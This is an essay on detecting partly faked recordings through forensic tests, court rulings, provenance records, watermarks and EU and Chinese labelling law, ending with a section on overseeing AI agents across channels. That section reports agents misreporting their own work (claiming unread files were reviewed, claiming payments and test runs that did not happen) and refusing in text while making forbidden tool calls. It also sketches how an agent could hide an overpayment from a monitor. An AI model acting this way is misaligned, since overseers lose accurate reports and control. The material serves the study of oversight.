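Background noise usually changes little from moment to moment, so an abrupt change can also expose an edit. *Digital Audio Tampering Detection Based on ENF Spatio-temporal Features Representation Learning* (2022) describes a method that compares the noise behind each syllable. It also describes the difficulty of separating noise from speech in very short passages, which are the ones a forger edits to change a word.

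### Why examiners need more than one test

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) says that examiners must not rely on any single analysis and should run every applicable test available. Nearly every sign of editing can have an innocent cause, and an edited recording can pass any one test by chance or because the forger prepared for it. Examiners can conclude that the recording is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the examination is inconclusive.

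The guidance has no formula for combining the results. Examiners don't average them, so ten normal results need not outweigh one clear splice. But extra tests bring extra false alarms, as extra detectors do, and several odd results may have the same innocent cause. For example, emailing a file through a program that compresses it could alter its structure, metadata and compression history.

A case in Puerto Rico shows how hard it is to weigh several signs. *When Voices Lie* describes a 76-second recording of a phone call that Fernández and Flores Báez examined for a court in 2025. They isolated two utterances of the name "Keishla" and compared them with reference recordings of the alleged speaker. The disputed voice had a pitch of 336 to 384 Hz, compared with 227 to 253 Hz in the references. It also had unusual vowel resonances and no audible breaths. The recording contained clicks, as well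 as call-waiting tones that seemed to come from another device. The examiners concluded that someone had assembled the call from pieces, probably with AI-generated speech.

The tones and clicks are some evidence of assembly, although phone calls can contain clicks for other reasons. The pitch is less convincing because the reference speaker said the name into a studio microphone in a sound-treated room, and people often raise their pitch when they call out a name. High pitch also makes vowel resonances harder to measure. A good clone would presumably match the speaker's normal pitch more closely. Fernández and Flores Báez don't describe any exemplars from a phone call or any analysis of the file's structure. They call their conclusion "undeniable", whereas SWGDE advises examiners to avoid claims of certainty about anything except known alterations.

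### When the question is whose voice it is

Comparing voices is a different forensic task from authenticating a recording. The examiner compares the disputed voice with a genuine sample and reports a likelihood ratio, which is above 1 when the evidence favours "same speaker" over "different speakers". A good clone can get a high ratio because the comparison does not test whether a human spoke.

In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), Malinka, Firc and colleagues studied two of the three examiners who routinely did this work in the Czech Republic. One of them analysed 20 recordings of four Czech public figures with the tools used in real cases. Each recording had four sentences. Some recordings were wholly synthetic, and others had only one synthetic sentence. The examiner knew that recordings could be wholly or partly synthetic, but not which ones were. The synthetic speech came from YourTTS,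 an open-source program from 2022, and a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs.

| Recordings, four of each kind | Likelihood ratios for "same speaker" | Examiner suspected synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 of 4 |
| YourTTS, all sentences | Below 1 | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, all sentences | 0.002 to 32.7 | 2 of 4 |
| YourTTS, one sentence | 215 in one case | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 of 4 |

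The software calculated each ratio over the whole recording, so three genuine sentences could outweigh one synthetic sentence. The examiner suspected synthesis in one YourTTS recording despite its ratio of 215, after noticing something odd between 13 and 17 seconds. This is a good reason to let local evidence override a whole-file score, but the examiner missed the synthetic sentence in three of the four ElevenLabs mixtures.

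Listening alone was also unreliable. In a separate test without tools or reference recordings, this examiner recognized all 16 genuine Czech sentences but only 4 of the 16 wholly synthetic ones from ElevenLabs. The other examiner caught all 16 synthetic sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Both expressed little certainty about nearly all the sentences they got wrong.

The study had too few recordings and examiners to show how often such errors happen in casework. Newer clones are probably harder to detect than the 2024 ones. Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the speaker's identity and the voice's origin separately. They would have laboratories use a detector's score only after testing the detector on similar recordings, and otherwise report the origin as inconclusive.

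### Separate guidance for sound and picture

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* takes much the same approach to pictures. It covers custody, exemplars, and global and local tests, and repeats the rule against relying on one analysis. Examiners look for inconsistent shadows or lighting, signs of repeated compression, and copied areas. They can also check for the faint noise pattern that a camera sensor leaves in every frame because each pixel responds slightly differently to light. A patch where the pattern is missing may have come from somewhere else.

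These tests cannot establish whether the filmed events were real. SWGDE points out that an unaltered camera file may show a scripted scene.

SWGDE says that examiners should also authenticate a video's sound, but refers them to its audio guidance for the method. None of the tests listed in the video guidance compares the sound with the picture. The audio guidance does not cover pictures or mention synthetic speech. A third SWGDE document, *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, covers still images. SWGDE's list of publications, which runs to July 2026, still gives version 1.3 of the audio guidance and version 1.2 of the video guidance, dated March 2024, as current.

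European laboratories have their own manual for audio, the *Best Practice Manual for Digital Audio Authenticity Analysis*. It covers methods, equipment, quality control and training, according to Fraunhofer IDMT's *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*. RedTech's *Fraunhofer’s Cuccovillo to head audio forensics group* reports that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published the manual in December 2022. Members of ENFSI's speech and audio group, one of the network's 17 expert groups, wrote it.

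An examiner who follows both SWGDE documents will check both the audio and the video, so a cloned voice over real footage should not pass simply because nobody examined the sound. But even if the examiner finds each stream "consistent with an original," the sound may not belong with the footage. Of these checks, only file structure analysis addresses that question, because the container holds both streams and may show that an editing program combined them.

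### Real footage with a replaced voice

Suppose someone uses a phone to film a mayor speaking in a council chamber. A forger keeps the video, replaces the audio with a cloned voice, and submits the result as the phone's original file. The table shows what each test might find in the forger's file and in a copy downloaded from social media.

| Test | Forger's file | Copy from a platform |
|---|---|---|
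| File structure and metadata | May show an editing program | Mostly lost, because the platform writes a new file |
| Comparison of data with the phone's original | Pictures may be identical while the sound differs | No exact match for either stream |
| Compression history of the sound | May differ from the phone's usual compression | Largely hidden by another compression |
| Sensor noise | Matches the phone | Weaker, and still no help with the voice |
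| Mains hum | May be absent or not match the room's lights | May survive if it was strong |
| Echo and background | Voice may not suit the chamber | Often still audible |
| Lips and words | May disagree | Usually still visible |

Comparing the suspect file's data with that of the phone's original file would be the most precise test, but it requires the original, which the forger has good reason to delete. A forger can replace the sound without recompressing the pictures, which leaves the picture data as the phone saved it. An examiner can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for each stream in both files. Matching hashes for the pictures and different hashes for the sound would show that the forger replaced the sound. SWGDE's video guidance recommends hashing streams to check that a conversion has not altered them, and the same method would work here.

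Uploading the video removes much of this evidence. According to SWGDE's audio guidance, once a recording is re-encoded, examiners can no longer analyse its original file format, although the sound may still be useful. The platform re-encodes every video, so a second compression no longer distinguishes the forgery. How well the weaker traces survive depends on the platform's settings and the quality of the upload. A signed record of the file's origin could help if the phone made one and the platform kept it.

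A more careful forger could use the audio from a genuine speech that the mayor gave in the same chamber a week earlier, recorded on the same phone. The voice, microphone and echo would all be right, and none of the sound would be synthetic. Examining the audio and video of an uploaded copy separately might then reveal nothing wrong, so an examiner would have to compare them, starting with whether the lip movements match the words.

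Examiners can also compare the hum with the pictures. Fluorescent lights flicker with the mains supply, so indoor video can capture the grid's drift too, as *An Automated Approach for Electric Network Frequency Estimation* explains. In Europe the lights flicker about 100 times a second. A camera taking 30 frames a second is too slow to follow that directly, but it can record a slower flicker of about 10 cycles a second that drifts with the supply. If the sound was recorded in a different week from the pictures, the two drifts should not match. This check would work even if the mayor's mouth were out of sight, but it would fail outdoors, in very short clips, or if compression had removed either signal.

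### What courts accept

Courts often decide whether a recording is authentic without any of these tests. Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who knows the recording can be enough.

That was enough in Burnley v. Valentin, which a federal court in Virginia decided on 18 March 2026. *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) reports that a man calling himself Tyrone Jackson phoned the employer of a man named Walburn and made accusations against Walburn. Walburn said the caller was his neighbour Burnley, who would have broken a legal settlement by making the call. Burnley replied that the voice was either someone else's or an AI clone of his own.

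Walburn and a manager at his company, LiveWire, swore that the file was an exact copy of the recorded call. Burnley objected that the company had not listed everyone with access to the file. The court ruled that a gap in the chain of custody does not bar a recording from evidence if other evidence shows that nobody has materially altered it. At a hearing, Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell listened to the recording and heard Walburn identify the voice. Asked how he recognised it, Walburn answered, "I have ears." Burnley declined to testify under oath that the voice was not his, and the judge found that Burnley had made the call.

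The sworn statements are good evidence that nobody changed the file after the call. Neither they nor a neighbour's recognition of the voice could rule out a caller who used a voice clone on the line. Other evidence made a clone unlikely. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) reports that, according to Walburn, the caller knew his home address and where he parked his work truck, and that Burnley had made similar accusations to a previous employer. The judge relied on the voice, the similar accusations and Burnley's refusal to testify. Neither account mentions a forensic examination.

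In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County Superior Court herself noticed that the voice was flat and disjointed and that the face kept repeating the same expressions. In September 2025, she found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake evidence and dismissed their case as a penalty. A judge would be much less likely to notice one altered sentence in a genuine recording.

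Some cases involving fake recordings end before the evidence is tested at trial. EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* follows the case of a man who used AI to make a recording that framed a Maryland school principal. The case ended in a plea deal and a four-month sentence. Courts may now be paying more attention to authentication. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that defence lawyers see a recent decision by New York's high court as a call for more careful verification of video.

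### Proposed federal rules

US rule-makers have considered two changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, but neither is in force. One of them, Rule 707, would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Rule 707 would probably also have covered a deepfake detector's score presented without an expert to explain it.

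The proposal drew more than 70 written public comments, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules did not send it forward after its meeting on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted, but not approved, Rule 901(c) specifically for suspected deepfakes. Under the draft described in the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), a party that challenges a recording must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is a deepfake. The party offering the recording must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the one Walburn had to meet.

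The committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

Someone challenging a partly fake recording could have difficulty with the first step of Rule 901(c), because a detector's score for the whole file may not reveal one false sentence. A misleading splice of genuine speech might not count as a deepfake, in which case the challenger would have to rely on the existing rules.

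*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came to light in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Rule 901(c) would probably not have prevented the indictment, because a grand jury can indict someone before the defence has a chance to challenge the evidence at a hearing.

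## Signatures, watermarks and labels for partly synthetic media

Detectors and forensic examiners look for traces that a forger left by accident. Alternatively, the camera, voice generator or editing program can record what it did at the time, so that people can look up where each part of a recording came from.

A signed origin record is a digitally signed list of statements about how a file was made. If the signature is valid, the holder of a particular key vouched for those statements and nobody has changed them or the file since, but the statements may still be false.

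A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound or picture that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Finding one is strong evidence that a particular company's tool processed at least some of the content. A file with neither a record nor a watermark may be genuine, may come from a tool that adds neither, or may have lost them.

### A signed record for a mixed video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes the main standard for signed records, which it calls Content Credentials. Suppose a town council films its mayor speaking Welsh and replaces her voice with an AI-generated English one. Under the scheme in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the council's tools could build the record like this:

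1. The camera signs the original video, with a hash that ties the record to that exact file.
2. The voice generator signs its sound file and tags it as made entirely by AI.
3. The editing program opens the video and lists it as the parent ingredient. Ingredients are source files, and each can keep its own signed record.
4. The council's editor lays the voice over the pictures. The program records this action, with the time, and lists the sound file as a component ingredient.
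5. The program tags the result as a composite that contains AI-made material.
6. The program calculates a hash of the finished video and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

C2PA has two tags for composites, one for material enhanced, corrected or added to with generative AI, and one for a mix of elements of which at least one is AI-made. The mayor's video fits the second better, though the difference between them is small. In C2PA's example of adding an AI-made element to an existing file, the action has the tag for purely AI-made material, because the tag describes the added element. A platform that searched for only one of these tags would miss some mixed files.

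Neither composite tag identifies the false part, but the record can do so by marking a region. C2PA's examples are a face replaced within a rectangle of the frame between 32.5 and 47 seconds, and a sung phrase replaced between 68 and 72 seconds. A region can also be a single track. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes software for reading these records, says that a "track_id" of 2 in an MP4 video refers to the file's second track. The council could therefore mark the sound as generated and leave the pictures unmarked. However, a record is still valid if it doesn't mark a region.

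The list of ingredients could expose a false pairing of genuine material, which a synthesis detector cannot do. If someone combined the mayor's pictures with her real speech from a week earlier, the record would list two source files with different dates. But a forger has no reason to use a program that keeps such a record, or to leave the record in the file.

### When the record is missing or wrong

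If someone replaces the voice in a signed video but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Removing the record is easier, and the video then looks like any other unsigned file. Records are also often lost by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format can all destroy them.

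A copy of the record may survive even if the file loses its own, because C2PA lets publishers store records separately, for example in the cloud. The standard also allows people to find the stored copy using a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. This helps only if the publisher stored a copy and the person checking the video has a tool that looks for it.

A valid record can also list an ingredient that has no record of its own. The checking program reports the ingredient's origin as unknown but does not reject the file. The signer can state that such an ingredient is AI-made, but viewers then have only the signer's statement to rely on.

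A forger could also sign a false record that describes a cloned voice as an ordinary human edit. The signature would be valid, so the viewer would have to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, covers only whether the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. Even a camera that works correctly can produce a misleading record if someone points it at a screen playing a deepfake.

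### Watermarks that mark each passage

A watermark is part of the sound or picture, so it can survive some changes that destroy an attached provenance record. Some watermarks also show which passage came from a generator. AudioSeal, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, does this for speech.

One neural network takes in speech and produces a very quiet signal of the same length, which the program adds to the speech. A second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the watermark is present separately for each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. During training, the researchers removed the watermark from random stretches and taught the detector to tell marked stretches from unmarked ones. They also distorted the sound so that the detector would still work after ordinary editing. The watermark can carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 versions of a voice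 generator.

If a forger uses a generator with this watermark to replace half a second of a one-minute recording, the detector should give high probabilities for about 8,000 of the 960,000 samples, all in one place. As with other detectors, averaging the probabilities over the whole file would hide the replaced passage.

AudioSeal cannot detect a cloned voice from a generator that doesn't add its watermark, and forgers can choose such a generator. A forger who has a copy of the detector can also alter the audio until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

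A broadcaster could instead use this kind of watermark to mark an entire genuine speech before publishing it. Because the broadcaster knows that the mark originally covered the whole speech, a gap would suggest that someone had inserted or replaced a passage. A deleted sentence would be harder to spot because the speech on both sides of the cut would still be marked.

### What the public tools can check

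SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. Google uses versions of it for images, sound, video and text from its own generators, and OpenAI has adopted it for images and sound. This table shows what OpenAI covered in late November 2026:

| Content | Marks in OpenAI's output | Who can check for them |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Content Credentials and SynthID | Anyone |
| Sound | SynthID | Anyone |
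| Text | A watermark called textGrain, for ChatGPT in the EU and for business customers who turn it on | Approved research organisations |
| PDF files | Content Credentials | Anyone |
| Video | None, since OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora | Nobody |

OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and began watermarking text in the EU in October. Coverage still varies by product and model. The text watermark is much less reliable than a signature. At a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. The company later strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was weaker.

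The public tool, OpenAI Verify, accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but not videos. To check a video for an OpenAI voice, someone has to extract the audio and upload it. Clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results, and very short clips can fail, so the tool may well miss a single replaced word.

Different marks in the same file can also give different results. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows an image with a valid Content Credential but no detected SynthID watermark. The program it describes leaves out checks that do not apply to a file type instead of reporting that they found nothing. This is good practice because an editor could easily mistake "not checked" for "clean".

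Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but Google's Gemini app recognises only content from Google's own tools, according to a Google help page quoted in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). A negative result from Gemini therefore does not rule out a voice generated with OpenAI's tools.

### A result for one stream does not cover the file

If a detector finds a watermark in a video's sound, the pictures may still be genuine. The same is true the other way round.

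| Watermark in the sound | Watermark in the pictures | What an editor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | AI tools processed at least part of both streams |
| Found | Not found | An AI tool processed at least part of the sound, and the pictures could be real or fake |
| Not found | Found | An AI tool processed at least part of the pictures, and the sound could be real or fake |
| Not found | Not found | Either stream could still be real or fake |

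A watermark in a single still from a video doesn't establish how the sound was made, or even which tools made the moving pictures. In October 2026, fact-checkers at Lead Stories uploaded one still from the bear video to OpenAI Verify, which found a SynthID watermark, and they concluded that OpenAI's tools had made the video. Another program rated a nine-second clip 92.7% likely to be AI-generated, so the video very probably was synthetic. But someone might have generated a still image with ChatGPT and animated it with another company's program, and Lead Stories reports no Verify check of the sound.

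A clean result can be weak evidence even about the stream that was checked. Suppose that half of the suspicious voices a newsroom receives are clones, that 30% of clones come from generators with a watermark the newsroom can check, and that the check finds 90% of those watermarks. The check then misses 73% of the clones. If it never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that a voice is a clone only from 50% to 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.5), or about 42%. The check also doesn't test the pictures.

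People can also use a watermark to discredit something real. Someone could ask ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph and then present the resulting watermark as proof that the photograph is fake. OpenAI warns that its tool cannot show how much of the content its models generated or edited.

Checks are more useful when they report on each stream separately. In December 2025, Google added a video check to Gemini that looks for SynthID in both the sound and the pictures and can report which seconds contain it.

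### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must give the output detectable marks that software can read. Organisations that use such systems professionally must tell people when they publish a deepfake. A later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

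A recording that mixes AI-made and human-made material needs a mark, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2026). The guidelines are not binding. The Commission first approved them as a draft, and its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

The main exception for partial cases is "standard editing", which prepares existing content for publication without adding new content or materially changing its meaning, style or intent. A related exception covers AI systems that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission's examples include these:

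| Change made with AI | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Removing noise or sharpening a picture | No, if the meaning stays the same |
| Blurring faces or slightly changing the playback speed | No |
| Translating text | No |
| Generating realistic speech in a specific person's voice | Yes |
| Replacing a face | Yes |
| Adding or removing people or objects | Yes, if this changes the meaning |

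A translated transcript therefore needs no mark, but a dub in a clone of the speaker's voice does. Removing hum from a recording is exempt, though removing a siren that shows what was happening might not be. The guidelines exempt very short written outputs, such as single words and captions, but don't exempt short speech. A provider whose tool generates one spoken "not" would presumably have to mark it, although the Act requires reliable marking only as far as technically feasible. Splicing a real speech by hand falls outside Article 50 because it involves no AI.

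The Commission says that providers must mark both the pictures and the sound in video with synchronised sound. It is less clear what a provider should do when its program adds a generated voice to real footage, since an AI watermark in the pictures would wrongly suggest that they were synthetic too.

The separate duty to disclose deepfakes depends on whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful, regardless of whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone. Removing a passer-by or adjusting the volume would usually not make a recording a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a news picture might. Publishers must disclose a deepfake by the time people first see or hear it, and a hidden watermark is not enough. Satire and fiction may use a less intrusive notice. The rule does not apply to private people acting for personal reasons, who include many of those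 who share political fakes.

### The EU code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code, which experts drafted and published on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

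Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) explains that signatories must use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for images, sound and video that people share online. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, they must also preserve existing marks when a user feeds marked material into their systems, as far as technically feasible. This could help with mixed files, because a lip-syncing program would keep the footage's original record.

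Earlier drafts of the code dealt with mixed files more directly. In the first draft, providers were to keep marks detectable even when someone altered only one modality, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. Mondaq describes a draft in which each part of a multimodal output would carry its own compatible signal. Orrick's table of the final code's marking measures lists no such requirement.

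Visible labels are even less specific. Organisations that sign the code must put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label on a deepfake video, but the code only encourages them to say whether AI generated or modified the content. If a video combined real footage with a cloned voice, the icon could leave viewers unsure which part was fake.

Checking will remain laborious for now, because people have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together or to add a public signal that shows which detector to use.

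### China's labelling rules

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI-generated and AI-synthesised text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Services must put a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. If the content could mislead the public, as imitated voices and swapped faces could, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. A user can ask for a version without the visible label but must then accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

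Chinese platforms must also check uploads. If a file's metadata contains the hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the notice must say that the content is possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, the notice must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The wording depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how much of the file is synthetic, so a real video with one cloned sentence could get the same notice as a fully AI-generated video.

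## Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent that writes an email, generates an image and makes a phone call produces output in several channels, much as a video does. Someone who checks each output separately might miss a fault in how they fit together. But an agent's overseers have records and powers that someone examining a found video lacks, which may make the fault much easier to catch.

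An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, not just by answering questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded instructions. Most agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as a mail server or a bank's payment system.

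### What an overseer can see

Suppose a company's AI agent handles its supplier bills, and the company owes £1,480 for eight chairs at £185 each. The agent emails the finance manager a summary with the correct total, but attaches an image of an invoice for eight chairs at £230 each, or £1,840. Then it phones her to say it has paid the invoice. The email is accurate, the sums on the invoice add up, and the voice is clear. Only someone who compares the email with the image will notice the £360 difference, and neither shows how much the agent paid.

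An overseer may have up to eight channels to look at:

| Channel | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Emails and chat replies | The correct summary, £1,480 |
| Written reasoning | Text the model writes while deciding what to do | Perhaps a note on which invoice to attach |
| Tool calls | Requests to other programs, and their replies | Requests to send the email and make the payment |
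| Files | Documents the agent reads or changes | The purchase order |
| Screen actions | Clicks, typing and screenshots | Any steps on the bank's website |
| Images | Pictures the agent makes or attaches | The invoice for £1,840 |
| Speech | Calls and spoken replies | "I've paid the invoice" |
| Effects in the world | What changes as a result | Money leaving the account |

### Two different risks

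One risk is that someone deceives the agent. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted one, three or five false passages among the ten that an agent retrieved. They measured how often the agent reached a wrong verdict, excluding cases where it declined to give one. In the invoice example, a fraudster could send the agent a forged bill. The agent would be in the same position as a newsroom that receives a doctored video, and would need the same kinds of check.

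The other risk is that the agent's own outputs mislead people when combined, even if nobody has deceived it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case in which an agent making a booking clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a payment confirmation that had not appeared. After another click, it claimed to see the reservation details, although the browser still showed the payment page. It then added events to a calendar based on those details, and the entries would have looked ordinary to anyone who checked only the calendar.

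### The argument

This second risk leads to an argument with four premises:

1. An agent can spread an act over several channels that each look acceptable.
2. Many monitors read only one channel. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's outputs or records to find misbehaviour.
3. A check of one channel cannot detect a fault that lies in the relation between channels.
4. No other safeguard compares the channels.

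If all four are true, some faults will go unseen.

Reviewers can test the argument about agents as they would a safety case, even though it tries to show a gap in safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety engineers in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long written safety cases. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a particular claim might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for each claim and marks those that remain open, but notes that an open defeater does not necessarily invalidate the case.

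### If everything is synthetic, what counts as false?

Unlike a video that mixes real and fake footage, an agent's output is all synthetic, so a detector of AI-made material could correctly flag the email, the invoice image and the voice without revealing anything wrong. The better question to ask about an agent is therefore whether its outputs accurately reflect what it did, not whether they are genuine or fake.

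In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim. They define overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. They gave 12 models sets of files to review and counted a file as read if the model had received even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 27.5%.

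The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday work. But the tests show how checking each channel separately can miss a fault. "I reviewed every file" is an ordinary sentence, and opening most of the files in a folder is ordinary behaviour, so the claim can be recognised as false only by comparing it with the record of what the agent opened. Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that looked at every file.

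A voice agent's words can differ from its actions in the same way. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents in 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card service. One agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the record showed only one replacement request and no cancellation. The researchers counted conservatively and found at least 27 such mismatches among 1,290 failed test criteria. However, they relied on an AI judge's explanations and did not check the judge against human labels.

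Some disagreements between channels are easier to catch. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text while carrying it out with a tool call. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where its text refused. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that refusals in chat were a poor guide to what models did with tools. Someone who read only the text would be misled, but a forbidden tool call is visibly wrong by itself. As with a cloned voice over real footage, an examiner can catch it by checking the right channel, without comparing the two. The wrong invoice is harder to catch because an invoice for £1,840 breaks no rule.

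*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. For example, one might be able to read customer records and the other to email outsiders. Checking each agent separately therefore cannot guarantee that the pair is safe. The proof is about what agents can do, not whether their outputs agree, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

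### Honest mistakes

Mismatches often have innocent causes. The agent in the example may have attached an old version of the invoice. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) points out that voice and text go through different processing steps, so an agent can answer the same prompt differently depending on which it uses. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with eight participants, the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the screenshot of what it had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, 10.3% of its total, as cases where an agent misstated its own actions. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had missed one.

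The argument holds whether or not the agent is deceitful. If the agent paid £1,840, the company has lost £360 whatever the reason. Smyth and colleagues' definition also makes no assumption about intent.

But intent does affect what a check can achieve. If most mismatches are slips, whoever responds to an alarm should correct the record before accusing the agent of lying. An agent that made a slip has done nothing to hide it, but one trying to conceal an overpayment could put £1,840 in the email as well, just as a forger can redraw a speaker's lips to match a false voice. The email and the image would then agree, and the overseer would need the purchase order to find the overpayment.

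### Do monitors really read only one channel?

Many overseers see only part of what an agent does. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents at the end of 2025. Public documents described detailed action records with visible reasoning for ten of them. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that monitoring does not check whether images match the text that describes them or whether audio matches its transcript.

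People also tend to look at the final result. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work and mostly reviewed the output afterwards. Outside parties may see even less. A bank may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In the invoice example, the bank would see a valid payment to a real supplier.

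An agent's final report is a poor substitute for the other channels. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The reports covered about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. The greater problem is that some claims had no basis in the record. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

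Still, most agents work mainly with text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 93% of the working agents it surveyed accept written language as input. Emails, tool calls and many files are also text, so one language model can read them all. Even when an agent uses images and speech, one multimodal model might be able to read every channel, unlike a newsroom's separate detectors for sound and picture.

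This is a good objection, and it will apply to many current agents. But it may weaken as agents change, because the survey found that developers' largest planned expansions were all into non-text material. A monitor that receives two channels may also fail to compare them properly, as some deepfake detectors do.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich encountered this problem when they gave an AI model agents' claims along with possible supporting actions from the logs. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand:

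| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Person found support** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person found no support** | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person found unsupported. These were claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, so they were probably harder than average. But the model accepted too many even though it was given both channels. For the invoice, having a program extract and compare the two totals would be safer than asking a model whether everything seems consistent.

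### Could a complete log settle the matter?

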